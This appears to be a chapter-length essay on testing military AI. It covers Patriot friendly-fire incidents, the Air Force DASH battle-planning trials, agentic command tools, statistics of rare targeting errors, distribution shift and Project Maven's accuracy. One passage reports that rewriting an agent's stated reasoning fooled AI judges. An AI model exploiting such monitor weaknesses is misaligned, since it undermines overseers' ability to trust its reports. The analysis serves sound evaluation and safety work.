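During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American fighter aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

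The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one. As with the drone, the error rate depends heavily on the unit used. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. But two of the eleven missiles and aircraft in these engagements, or 18%, were friendly.

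Many training exercises had already revealed part of the problem. Aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, known as Mode IV. The Board wrote that Mode IV's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The public summary doesn't establish whether earlier tests had also shown Patriot classifying aircraft as missiles, and the full report is classified.

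The Army had only one flight simulator for Patriot's initial operational test, so it could test only one battery at a time. Such a test reveals little about how well batteries share information. The Board found that a battery in Iraq could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes even to its own headquarters.

Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, crews faced nine missiles in thirty days, and there were thousands of friendly flights for each missile. A trial with mostly incoming missiles would have rewarded crews for habits that were dangerous in Iraq.

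SpaceNews summed up the review as finding that Patriot had too much autonomy. The Defense Science Board was more cautious. It described a complex chain of failures and often had too little data to say exactly what went wrong, so the case doesn't prove that automation bias killed the aircrew. The Board recommended fixing Mode IV, improving the links between air-defence systems, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. None of the dead were civilians, but an airliner in the same airspace would have depended on many of the same safeguards.

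### DASH and the 400-fold speedup

Decision-support tools are supposed to leave more of the decision to the operator. In July 2025, the US Air Force held DASH-2, the second experiment in a series called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and a military team had two weeks to write software that would choose the best available weapon for a target.

Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. From these figures, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that AI was 400 times faster per plan. AI was 120 times faster if we compare only the total times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave a figure of 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*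 (2025). The article doesn't explain how the Air Force calculated that figure.

Not all the AI's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Such a mistake is harder to catch than an absurd plan because the weapon seems to suit the target until someone checks the weather.

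The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". That could be true even though some of its plans were unworkable, because people make unworkable plans too. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single fix would reportedly have raised this above 90%.

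AI tools can produce more plans than a crew has time to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, checking 6,000 plans would take one person almost 17 hours. A crew would look only at the top of the list, so testers should score the plans near the top and, above all, the one the crew chooses.

Later runs reported results differently:

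| Run | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1, 2025 | An earlier planning step | 7 times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 16 to 400 times faster | Errors similar to people's |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Build a fuller battle plan | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best tools 97% workable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning steps in sequence | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one | No error rate |

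Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, reports the DASH-3 result. The result is impressive, but it compares the best machine results with typical human ones. It also doesn't show that developers had solved the cloud problem, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather and staff had to add its effects by hand. Operators' trust in the tools grew during the experiment, which is welcome if it is warranted, but testers would also need to know how many of the remaining bad plans the operators caught.

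MASH combined three kinds of tool from the earlier sprints. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had taken his team up to an hour "a week ago", and that with the tool they could do five or six. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. Testers could separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tool by having half the crews start with the tool and half without it. At the time, the Air Force was still analysing the data.

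In a more recent sprint, companies and operators could see performance measures after each trial, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Throughout the series, developers have worked beside the operators and changed their software in response to comments. This is a good way to improve a tool, but the final score then comes partly from people who helped shape the tool. An independent operational test would use a finished version, new crews and unfamiliar scenarios.

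DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the things battle managers consider when choosing a weapon. None of these accounts reports how often a plan got that risk wrong, or defines a "viable" plan. If the judges checked only whether the weapon could reach and destroy the target, a plan that would also destroy an occupied apartment block could count as viable.

### When the tool takes many steps

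Newer tools can do more than rank weapons. An agentic system is given a goal and selects its own sources, uses other software, stores information from earlier work and may delegate tasks to other AI agents. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use these agents to search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and argues that testers need to score the whole sequence of steps a system takes. Suppose a tool has to check whether a building is empty. It reads a two-year-old report, ignores this morning's drone video, and answers "empty". If the building happens to be empty, the tool gets full marks on a test that scores only the final answer, even though the same method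 could get a family killed the next time it is used.

Small errors also add up over many steps. If each of twenty steps has a 98% chance of being right, independent of the others, all twenty will be right only 67% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because a mistake in one becomes part of the input to the next. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore unfold differently, so testers have to repeat each scenario. If a tool chooses an occupied building in one run out of twenty, testers who run the scenario once have a 95% chance of missing the fault.

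Grouping similar cases, a standard way to reduce the number of tests, also becomes riskier. Richard and colleagues imagine a tool that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that can safely move. The other is protecting the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before its attack. Both proposals are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from each group might check only the harmless one.

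An agent's memory can also make old test results unreliable. After a month of collecting reports, an agent may behave differently from the copy that passed the test, even if nobody has changed its software. Testers can keep a frozen copy of the tested agent, give it and the agent in use the same new tasks, and investigate when their answers differ.

Reading thousands of long records is slow, so testers may use another AI model as a judge to grade them, but the judge also needs testing. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider AI judges better for exploring results and choosing which to examine than for certifying a system.

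They argue mostly from how these systems and test methods work, and ran no tests of their own. They leave methods for testing human supervision to later research, but suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. A 99% approval rate could come from an excellent tool or from an officer who has stopped checking. To tell which, testers can plant a few recommendations known to be dangerous, such as a strike on a building that video from the same morning shows to be occupied, and count how many the officer approves. The planted recommendations should be rare, scattered among hundreds of sound ones, or the officer will start looking for them.

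## The statistics of rare errors: sample size and base rates

Suppose the army has solved every problem described so far, so that the role players behave exactly as residents would, the mix of conditions matches the town where the platoon will fight, and nobody makes a scoring mistake. The drone has 300 encounters with residents, counted like the sightings in the earlier table, and its software marks no resident as a fighter. The trial still only sets an upper limit on how often the software marks residents as fighters.

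### What a clean record shows

If the software marks a share $p$ of residents, and each encounter is independent of the rest, the chance of $n$ encounters without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 5%, only about one trial in five million would have 300 clean encounters, so the testers can rule that rate out. With an error rate of 0.1%, 74% of trials would be clean, so they can't. By convention, testers rule out any rate at which a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. The limit is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

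$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 300 encounters the limit is 0.99%, so a trial with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 1% or more, no more than about 5% of 300-encounter trials would have no errors. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

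Lower limits take many more encounters, and so does each mistake:

| Error rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The mock town supplied 450 civilian sightings a week, so collecting 30,000 would take 67 weeks and cost about $4 million in role players' wages. Yet requiring an error rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't excessive, because a drone that sees 20,000 residents in a month would still mark about two of them at that rate.

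A test this strict also rejects good systems. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 285,000, which is 28 times better than the testers are trying to show. If they allow two errors in 63,000 encounters, a rate of about 1 in 57,000 gives the same 90% chance of passing, but they have to fly about twice as much.

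### Thirty residents on one flight

The 300 encounters probably come from about ten flights, with thirty residents in view on each. All thirty are seen in the same light and from the same height, with the same camera and operator. If low sun makes the software misclassify walking sticks as rifles, it may mark several people on one flight and nobody on the next.

Software failures often cluster like this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons. A system's surroundings can drift into conditions that trigger a fault and stay there for a while, an error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors, or the conditions can become steadily harder.

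A common correction, which survey statisticians also use, replaces the number of encounters with a smaller "effective" number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.2} \approx 44$$

Here $m$ is the number of encounters per flight, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same flight. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the software always marks either everyone or no one on a flight. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 encounters give as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 6.6%.

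A simple example can justify such a large correction. Suppose 26% of flights take place in low sun, where the software wrongly marks a quarter of the residents, and it makes no mistakes on other flights. Its overall error rate is 6.5%. Ten flights chosen at random have a 5% chance of including none in low sun, in which case the trial will record no errors. If the error rate varies more gradually between flights, the same correlation can give a limit closer to 3%, so 6.6% is a cautious figure.

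The remedy is to make more flights with fewer people on each. Thirty flights past ten residents each provide about as much information as 107 independent encounters, which gives a limit of 2.8%, but they take more flying time than ten flights past thirty residents each.

Testers also have to guess how correlated errors are, because a trial without errors gives no direct evidence of whether they cluster. The software's scores can help. If everyone's score rises on the same few flights, errors would probably cluster too. Salako and Zhao find that in some scenarios a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. One possible explanation is that a few scattered errors are evidence against clustering. Without that evidence, testers can't rule out that a cluster of errors is still to come.

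### When few people are fighters

A trial can also measure the error rate correctly and still give the commander the wrong idea of how far to trust a box on the screen. Take software with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and apply it to 1,000 people:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters marked | Residents marked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
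| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. But when half the people are fighters, nearly every box is right, and when one in a hundred is, about 85% of the boxes are on residents. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Testers have good reason to hire many hostile role players, since they can't measure recall without fighters to find. But the precision they measure then applies only to towns with the same share of fighters as the trial. They should report recall and the false-positive rate separately, and calculate precision for each base rate the platoon might meet, because an army's estimate of how many fighters are in a town may be badly wrong. If the commander thinks one person in twenty is a fighter, the formula gives a precision of 49%, but it falls to 15% if the true figure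 is one in a hundred.

To reach 95% precision in that town with the same recall, the software would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,100, roughly a hundred times lower. Showing this would take about 6,300 encounters with residents and no false positives. In a trial with 500 encounters, half of them with hostile role players, only 250 count towards that number, so even if none produced a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. It makes sense to hold some days with many fighters to measure recall, and others with none to collect encounters with residents.

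Records that combine false alarms and misses cause a similar problem. A log with four errors in 50,000 decisions looks excellent, but if only 2,000 of those decisions concerned residents and all four errors did, the software wrongly marked one resident in 500. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

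They also warn that ROC curves, which plot recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. On a graph whose axis runs from 0 to 100%, false-positive rates of 5% and 0.05% sit close together. But in a town where one person in a hundred is a fighter, most of the people flagged as fighters at the 5% rate would be civilians, while nearly all of those flagged at the 0.05% rate would be fighters.

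### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers ran into these limits long ago with aircraft and nuclear plants, where the required failure rates are far lower. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

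Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. The common faults appear early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less.

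*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and developers can only gain confidence that it hasn't by running the software for a long time again. A drone's developers face this problem whenever they retrain the recognition model.

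They also worked out what a long clean record is worth to someone with no other information. If software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, then, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours likewise requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

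In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The 8.8 billion miles mentioned earlier is how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their fatality rate to within 20%, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

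Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the shorter distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't settle the question about deaths alone. Waymo also collected these miles mostly in paid passenger service, so they don't contradict Kalra and Paddock, who asked what a company could prove before putting its cars into public service.

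These arguments may apply less strongly to a drone that looks for fighters, because an error rate of 1 in 10,000 residents is far less demanding than one failure in a billion hours. A trial of 30,000 encounters is large but possible. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that people often credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing the buyer can afford. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

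Butler and Finelli allowed an exception that seems to suit weapons. If software makes only one decision a day, and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. An armed drone also makes few decisions to strike, and testers can replay video quickly. But each test needs video of a different resident, and someone has to establish who each person really was. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up and its method of judging each answer now mattered more.

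### Adding what the testers already know

A trial is rarely the only evidence. The developer may have tested the software on stored images, and the army may have used an earlier version. Bayesian methods use this earlier evidence to set a starting probability, called a prior, and then update it with the trial's results.

The danger is that a convenient prior can contain assumptions nobody has justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious version. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the error rate is no worse than some ambitious goal $\epsilon$. The method then assumes the worst about everything else, which after $n$ clean encounters leaves this much confidence that the rate meets the actual requirement $p$:

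$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

One analysis of driverless cars sets the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers and the requirement at as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

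The same formula works for the drone, with a requirement of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million. An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs about 30,000 clean encounters, as in the simple calculation. One with 90% needs about 7,500, a quarter as many, and one with 10% needs about 52,000, nearly twice as many.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for a car, 90% confidence might come from a simple safety system that stops the car, is separate from its learned software, and can be verified by ordinary engineering methods. A drone could have a similar system to keep it inside a permitted area. But no simple, separate check can distinguish a resident from a fighter in ordinary clothes. That task depends on the learned model, whose reliability is in doubt.

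A developer might instead point to its record on similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if $n$ out of $n$ such projects succeeded, someone who started with no opinion should give the next a probability of success of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But each success would have to be a system that actually marked no more than one resident in a million, and a developer is unlikely to have eight systems with records good enough to show that.

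Strong priors can also increase the number of test miles needed after a failure. After a single death, an assessor who had 90% confidence in the goal needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion. Updates also require more testing. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor is 80% sure that a new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 170 million more miles, because the assessor's doubt about the update cancels much of the evidence from the old version.

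Bayesian methods are still worth using, partly because the assessor has to state the prior explicitly. A reader who thinks a prior of 90% is too generous can substitute 50% and see how the result changes.

### Concentrating on the hard cases

Testers learn very little from most encounters with an empty-handed adult at midday. They could instead use their flights to test the system on people who look more like fighters, and correct the results for this selection afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

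Suppose residents carrying long objects in poor light make up 2% of encounters in the town, and the software makes mistakes only with them. If testers stage 600 of these encounters and the software passes them all, they can be 95% confident that its error rate in such encounters is below 0.5%. Because these encounters are only 2% of the total, its overall error rate is then below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Testers sampling encounters at random would need about 30,000 without an error to establish the same limit.

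The smaller sample is enough only if both assumptions hold. If people are repairing roofs after a strike and hard cases make up 10% of encounters, the same 600 hard encounters show only that the overall error rate is below 1 in 2,000. If the software also sometimes marks people in easy scenes, testing only hard encounters won't detect it. Testers would need tens of thousands of easy encounters to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher in those scenes.

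Testers can film some of these cases cheaply in a peaceful town, and for the hard cases they can use failures found in simulation. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need detailed data that separates the types of error, fully specified priors or validated simulations. Testing on hard cases is an efficient way to find faults, but turning the results into an overall error rate requires knowing how common those cases are in the town where the system will be used.

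### Stopping early

In a sequential test, testers check after each encounter whether they have seen enough to decide, so they don't have to fix the number of encounters in advance.

Suppose testers would accept software that wrongly marks 1 resident in 1,000 and reject software that wrongly marks 1 in 100, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good software and a 5% risk of accepting the bad. Each clean encounter is slightly more likely with the good software, and each mistake is ten times more likely with the bad. The standard test combines these likelihoods and stops when the results so far are 19 times more likely with one than with the other. If there are no mistakes, it accepts the software after about 326 encounters. A single mistake adds about 254 to that number, and the test rejects the software if two mistakes occur in the first 185 encounters.

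This can save a lot of flying and expose fewer role players to a pointless trial when the software is bad, but it saves little when the software is good. To choose between error rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 with the same risks, the testers need about 33,000 error-free encounters, slightly more than the simple calculation requires for 1 in 10,000.

Testers have to set the stopping rule before the first flight. Suppose a developer needs 300 encounters in a row without an error, and after each failure it makes a small change and starts again. If the changes leave the true error rate at 1%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%. A report on the successful attempt alone would look the same as a report on software that passed the first time, so testers should publish the number of attempts.

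### Comparing the software with soldiers

Soldiers also mistake civilians for fighters. Some argue that if soldiers do this more often than the software, waiting to use the software until its error rate falls to 1 in 10,000 would lead to more deaths. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 1993 about robotic surgery: human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. They added that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones because advanced technology also protects its users from the enemy. This trade-off is less attractive to residents, who bear the risk of errors without getting the protection.

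The comparison would allow much smaller trials. If soldiers marked 2% of residents as fighters, 150 encounters without an error would be enough to show that the software did better. But no armed force appears to publish how often its soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, as a share of the civilians they look at. Even a complete list of mistaken shootings wouldn't be enough to calculate this rate, because it would leave out the people soldiers looked at and correctly left alone, whom patrols have no reason to record.

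Road-safety researchers have the same trouble with driverless cars. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, American companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Researchers therefore can't work out crash rates for companies that don't volunteer their mileage.

The nearest military error rates don't involve civilians on the ground, and they differ by a factor of more than 4,000. West Point cadets had a 23% error rate in identifying aircraft, while Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. If testers took the cadets' rate as the human standard, a drone could beat it with 12 error-free encounters, but it would need 60,000 to beat the Patriot rate.

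Testers can instead take the human figure from the same trial, using the operators who watch the video without the boxes. This comparison is fair, but it takes more encounters than a clean record does, because both error rates are uncertain. If soldiers mark 2% of residents and the software marks 1%, testers need roughly 2,300 encounters for the soldiers and as many for the software to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the software marks only 0.1%, about 450 each are enough. Testers also need many different soldiers, since 300 judgments by one soldier are clustered in the same way as 300 encounters from ten flights.

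Testers also have to choose which soldiers to compare the software with. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones, though in other work it has used a hypothetical driver who is sober and watching the road. An army could similarly compare its software with an exhausted sentry or with a trained observer who has time to look twice, and might reach opposite conclusions.

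A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A soldier who looks at 200 residents in a day and wrongly marks 2% of them as targets makes four mistakes, while a drone that scans 10,000 and wrongly marks 1% makes 100. The number of people wrongly attacked, with the drone and without it, matters more to residents than the error rate. With the drone, that number depends on how many people it searches and how many of its mistakes the operators catch.

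The drone's mistakes are also less varied than soldiers'. Thirty soldiers have different weaknesses, so one may recognise a child with a pipe when another doesn't. If an army installs the same model on 500 drones, all of them will mark that child.

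## From trial results to combat: when the estimate carries over

Suppose the army has measured how often its drone wrongly marks residents of the mock town as fighters. A commander who wants to fly the drone over a real town needs to know the error rate there. That rate can differ even if the software is the same and the testers did everything right, because an error rate is an average over conditions, and a war has a different mix of conditions from a trial.

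### Three ways for the error rate to change

Let $s_c$ be the share of encounters with residents that take place in condition $c$, and $e_c$ the share of those encounters in which the software makes a mistake. The expected error rate is

$$E = \sum_c s_c \, e_c$$

Say the software wrongly marks 1% of residents in open ground and 10% in crowds, where a resident can seem to be holding something that belongs to the person behind. In a trial with 90% of encounters in the open, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In a war with 70% of encounters in crowds, it is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%. With the same software, the drone makes almost four times as many mistakes per resident in the war as in the trial.

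A "distribution shift" is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. It can affect the formula in three ways. The shares can change, as they did here. The war can include a condition that the testers never tried, so they have no error rate for it. Or the error rate within a condition can change because people on the ground change what they do. Testers can correct for changed shares by recalculating, but they need new flights for an untried condition or a change in behaviour.

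### Reweighting the results

If the testers know the war's mix of conditions, they can give each trial a weight: the condition's share in the war divided by its share in the trials. For 100 trials with one resident each, the weights are:

| Condition | Trials | Share in trials | Share in war | Weight of each trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open ground | 90 | 90% | 30% | 1/3 |
| Crowd | 10 | 10% | 70% | 7 |

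On average the weighted result is 7.3%, which is correct. But ten trials now carry 70% of the weight. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{90 \times (1/3)^2 + 10 \times 7^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{500} = 20$$

The 100 trials are about as informative as 20 trials with the right mix of conditions. The formula behind that figure assumes that results vary equally in both conditions. But errors are more common in crowds, so results there vary more, and allowing for this lowers the figure to about 15.

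With only ten trials in crowds, the weighted estimate depends heavily on luck, because each mistake in a crowd adds seven percentage points to it. About a third of the time, those ten trials would include no mistakes and the estimate would be about 0.3%. About a quarter of the time, they would include two or more, and the estimate would be at least 14%.

Testers who expect to reweight their results should plan the trials for it. In this example, splitting the 100 trials evenly between open ground and crowds would have cut the standard error for the crowded war from 6.6 percentage points to 3. If the war had turned out to be 90% open ground after all, the even split and the original plan would both have had a standard error of about 1.3 points.

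Testers still need to estimate what share of wartime encounters will take place in each condition. The Department of Defense manual on AI testing says that the independent test dataset will use existing scenarios, such as those written for defence planning. Testers can take the shares from these scenarios, but planners wrote them before the war, so the shares may be wrong. Moderate errors in the shares have a limited effect on the estimated error rate. If 90% of encounters take place in crowds instead of the expected 70%, the error rate is 9.1%, not 7.3%. No mix of these two conditions can push it above 10%, the rate in crowds, so a commander who knows nothing about the mix can plan for that rate.

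That limit holds only if "crowd" means the same thing in both places. Suppose the software wrongly marks 2% of residents in daytime crowds and 18% in crowds at dusk. Testers who flew over equal numbers of each would report an error rate of 10%. If shelling keeps people indoors until evening, so that 80% of crowds in the war gather at dusk, the rate is 14.8%. The testers could correct for this if they had recorded the time of every trial, but not if they had recorded only "crowd". Recording light, height and clothing takes little effort, and it is worth doing even when nobody plans to use the information, because the commander's question may come later.

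Some planners avoid the problem by assuming that the share of civilians is close to zero. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that people expect the US to accept more risk of error in a Pacific war than on land, and certainly more than in a city. She had heard the argument that civilian ships would have had time to leave, so everything in a given area of sea would be hostile. If so, it hardly matters how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. But a trial of the software can't test whether the fishing boats have left, and some crews will stay because they didn't hear the warning or can't afford to stop fishing.

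### Conditions nobody tried

Reweighting fails for an untried condition, because the weight would be the condition's share of encounters in the war divided by its share in the trials, which is zero. Suppose a fifth of the encounters in the war take place in smoke, the testers never flew in smoke, and the error rate in the remaining encounters is 7.3%. The overall error rate is then between 5.8%, if the system makes no mistakes in smoke, and 25.8%, if it always makes one. The testers could narrow that range with a few flights through smoke, but not with ten thousand more trials in clear air.

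Target-recognition software may give high confidence scores even when it meets something unfamiliar, so an operator can't rely on a low score as a signal to look twice. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an Air Force test of an experimental program that had done well in perfect conditions. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, which the sensor viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right about 25% of the time with the new data, but its confidence scores implied that it was right 90% of the time.

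Simpson blamed the training data. That is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't establish which of them caused the failure. He also gave no sample size. Air Force Times later described the 25% as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a second set of sensor data, not combat.

The false confidence is more worrying than the low score, because designers often plan for the software to handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. If its confidence ratings stay high in unfamiliar conditions, it sends the operator few cases when the operator is most needed. Testers can check the ratings against the share of correct answers, but they have to do this separately for each condition, because ratings that are accurate at one angle may be badly wrong at another.

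### Project Maven's changing accuracy

Published accuracy figures for the Pentagon's Project Maven range from below 30% to about 80%. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the programme, writes that special operators who received the software in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. According to the review, more than half of its detections were wrong even after they began to find some use for it.

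Both figures could be right, because they may come from different places and may measure different things. Suppose one object in ten is of interest, and the software correctly classifies 80% of those objects and 80% of the rest. Its accuracy is 80%, but 69% of the objects it flags are not of interest.

The best-known comparison with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. As Air Force Times summarises it, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for the analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The 60% is an average like the one in the formula. If, for example, it came from 70% accuracy in good conditions and 30% in bad ones, with bad conditions a quarter of the time, then a winter campaign with bad conditions 60% of the time would lower the average to 46%. Air Force Times gives no figure for analysts in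 bad weather, but they presumably do worse then too, so the gap in those conditions could be larger or smaller than 24 points.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven wasn't adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, according to Manson. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. The retraining seems to have worked. Kraus reports that by May an American corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, sometimes 70 a day with Maven's help, and once 267.

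Retraining overnight is a sensible response to a distribution shift, but it leaves no time for an operational test of the new model. A column of tanks on a road is also unusually easy to recognise, so a model that learned from it might do worse with a single tank under trees, or might mark a line of snow-covered lorries as tanks.

These figures are out of date, because the models have changed many times since. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page by NGA, the US agency that took over much of Maven, lists among its successes models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That may well be true, but a commander would need to know under which conditions it holds, because a model could beat analysts on average by doing very well in clear weather and still be far worse than them in fog.

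Recent accounts of recognition on board drones are less encouraging. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the autonomous drones she had investigated. Engineers had adapted Maven's models to recognise Chinese warships, and the models sometimes did, but the engineers had trouble installing them on many different kinds of drone. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where the targets are in the open.

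Scores for finding objects also leave out what matters most to civilians, which is whether they are told apart from fighters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019 during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. This vehicle would count as a success in a table of detections, because the software was looking for vehicles and found one. Even if a detection score carried over perfectly from Somalia to Syria, it would not help anyone decide who was in the vehicle.

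### A bomblet measured on the range and in war

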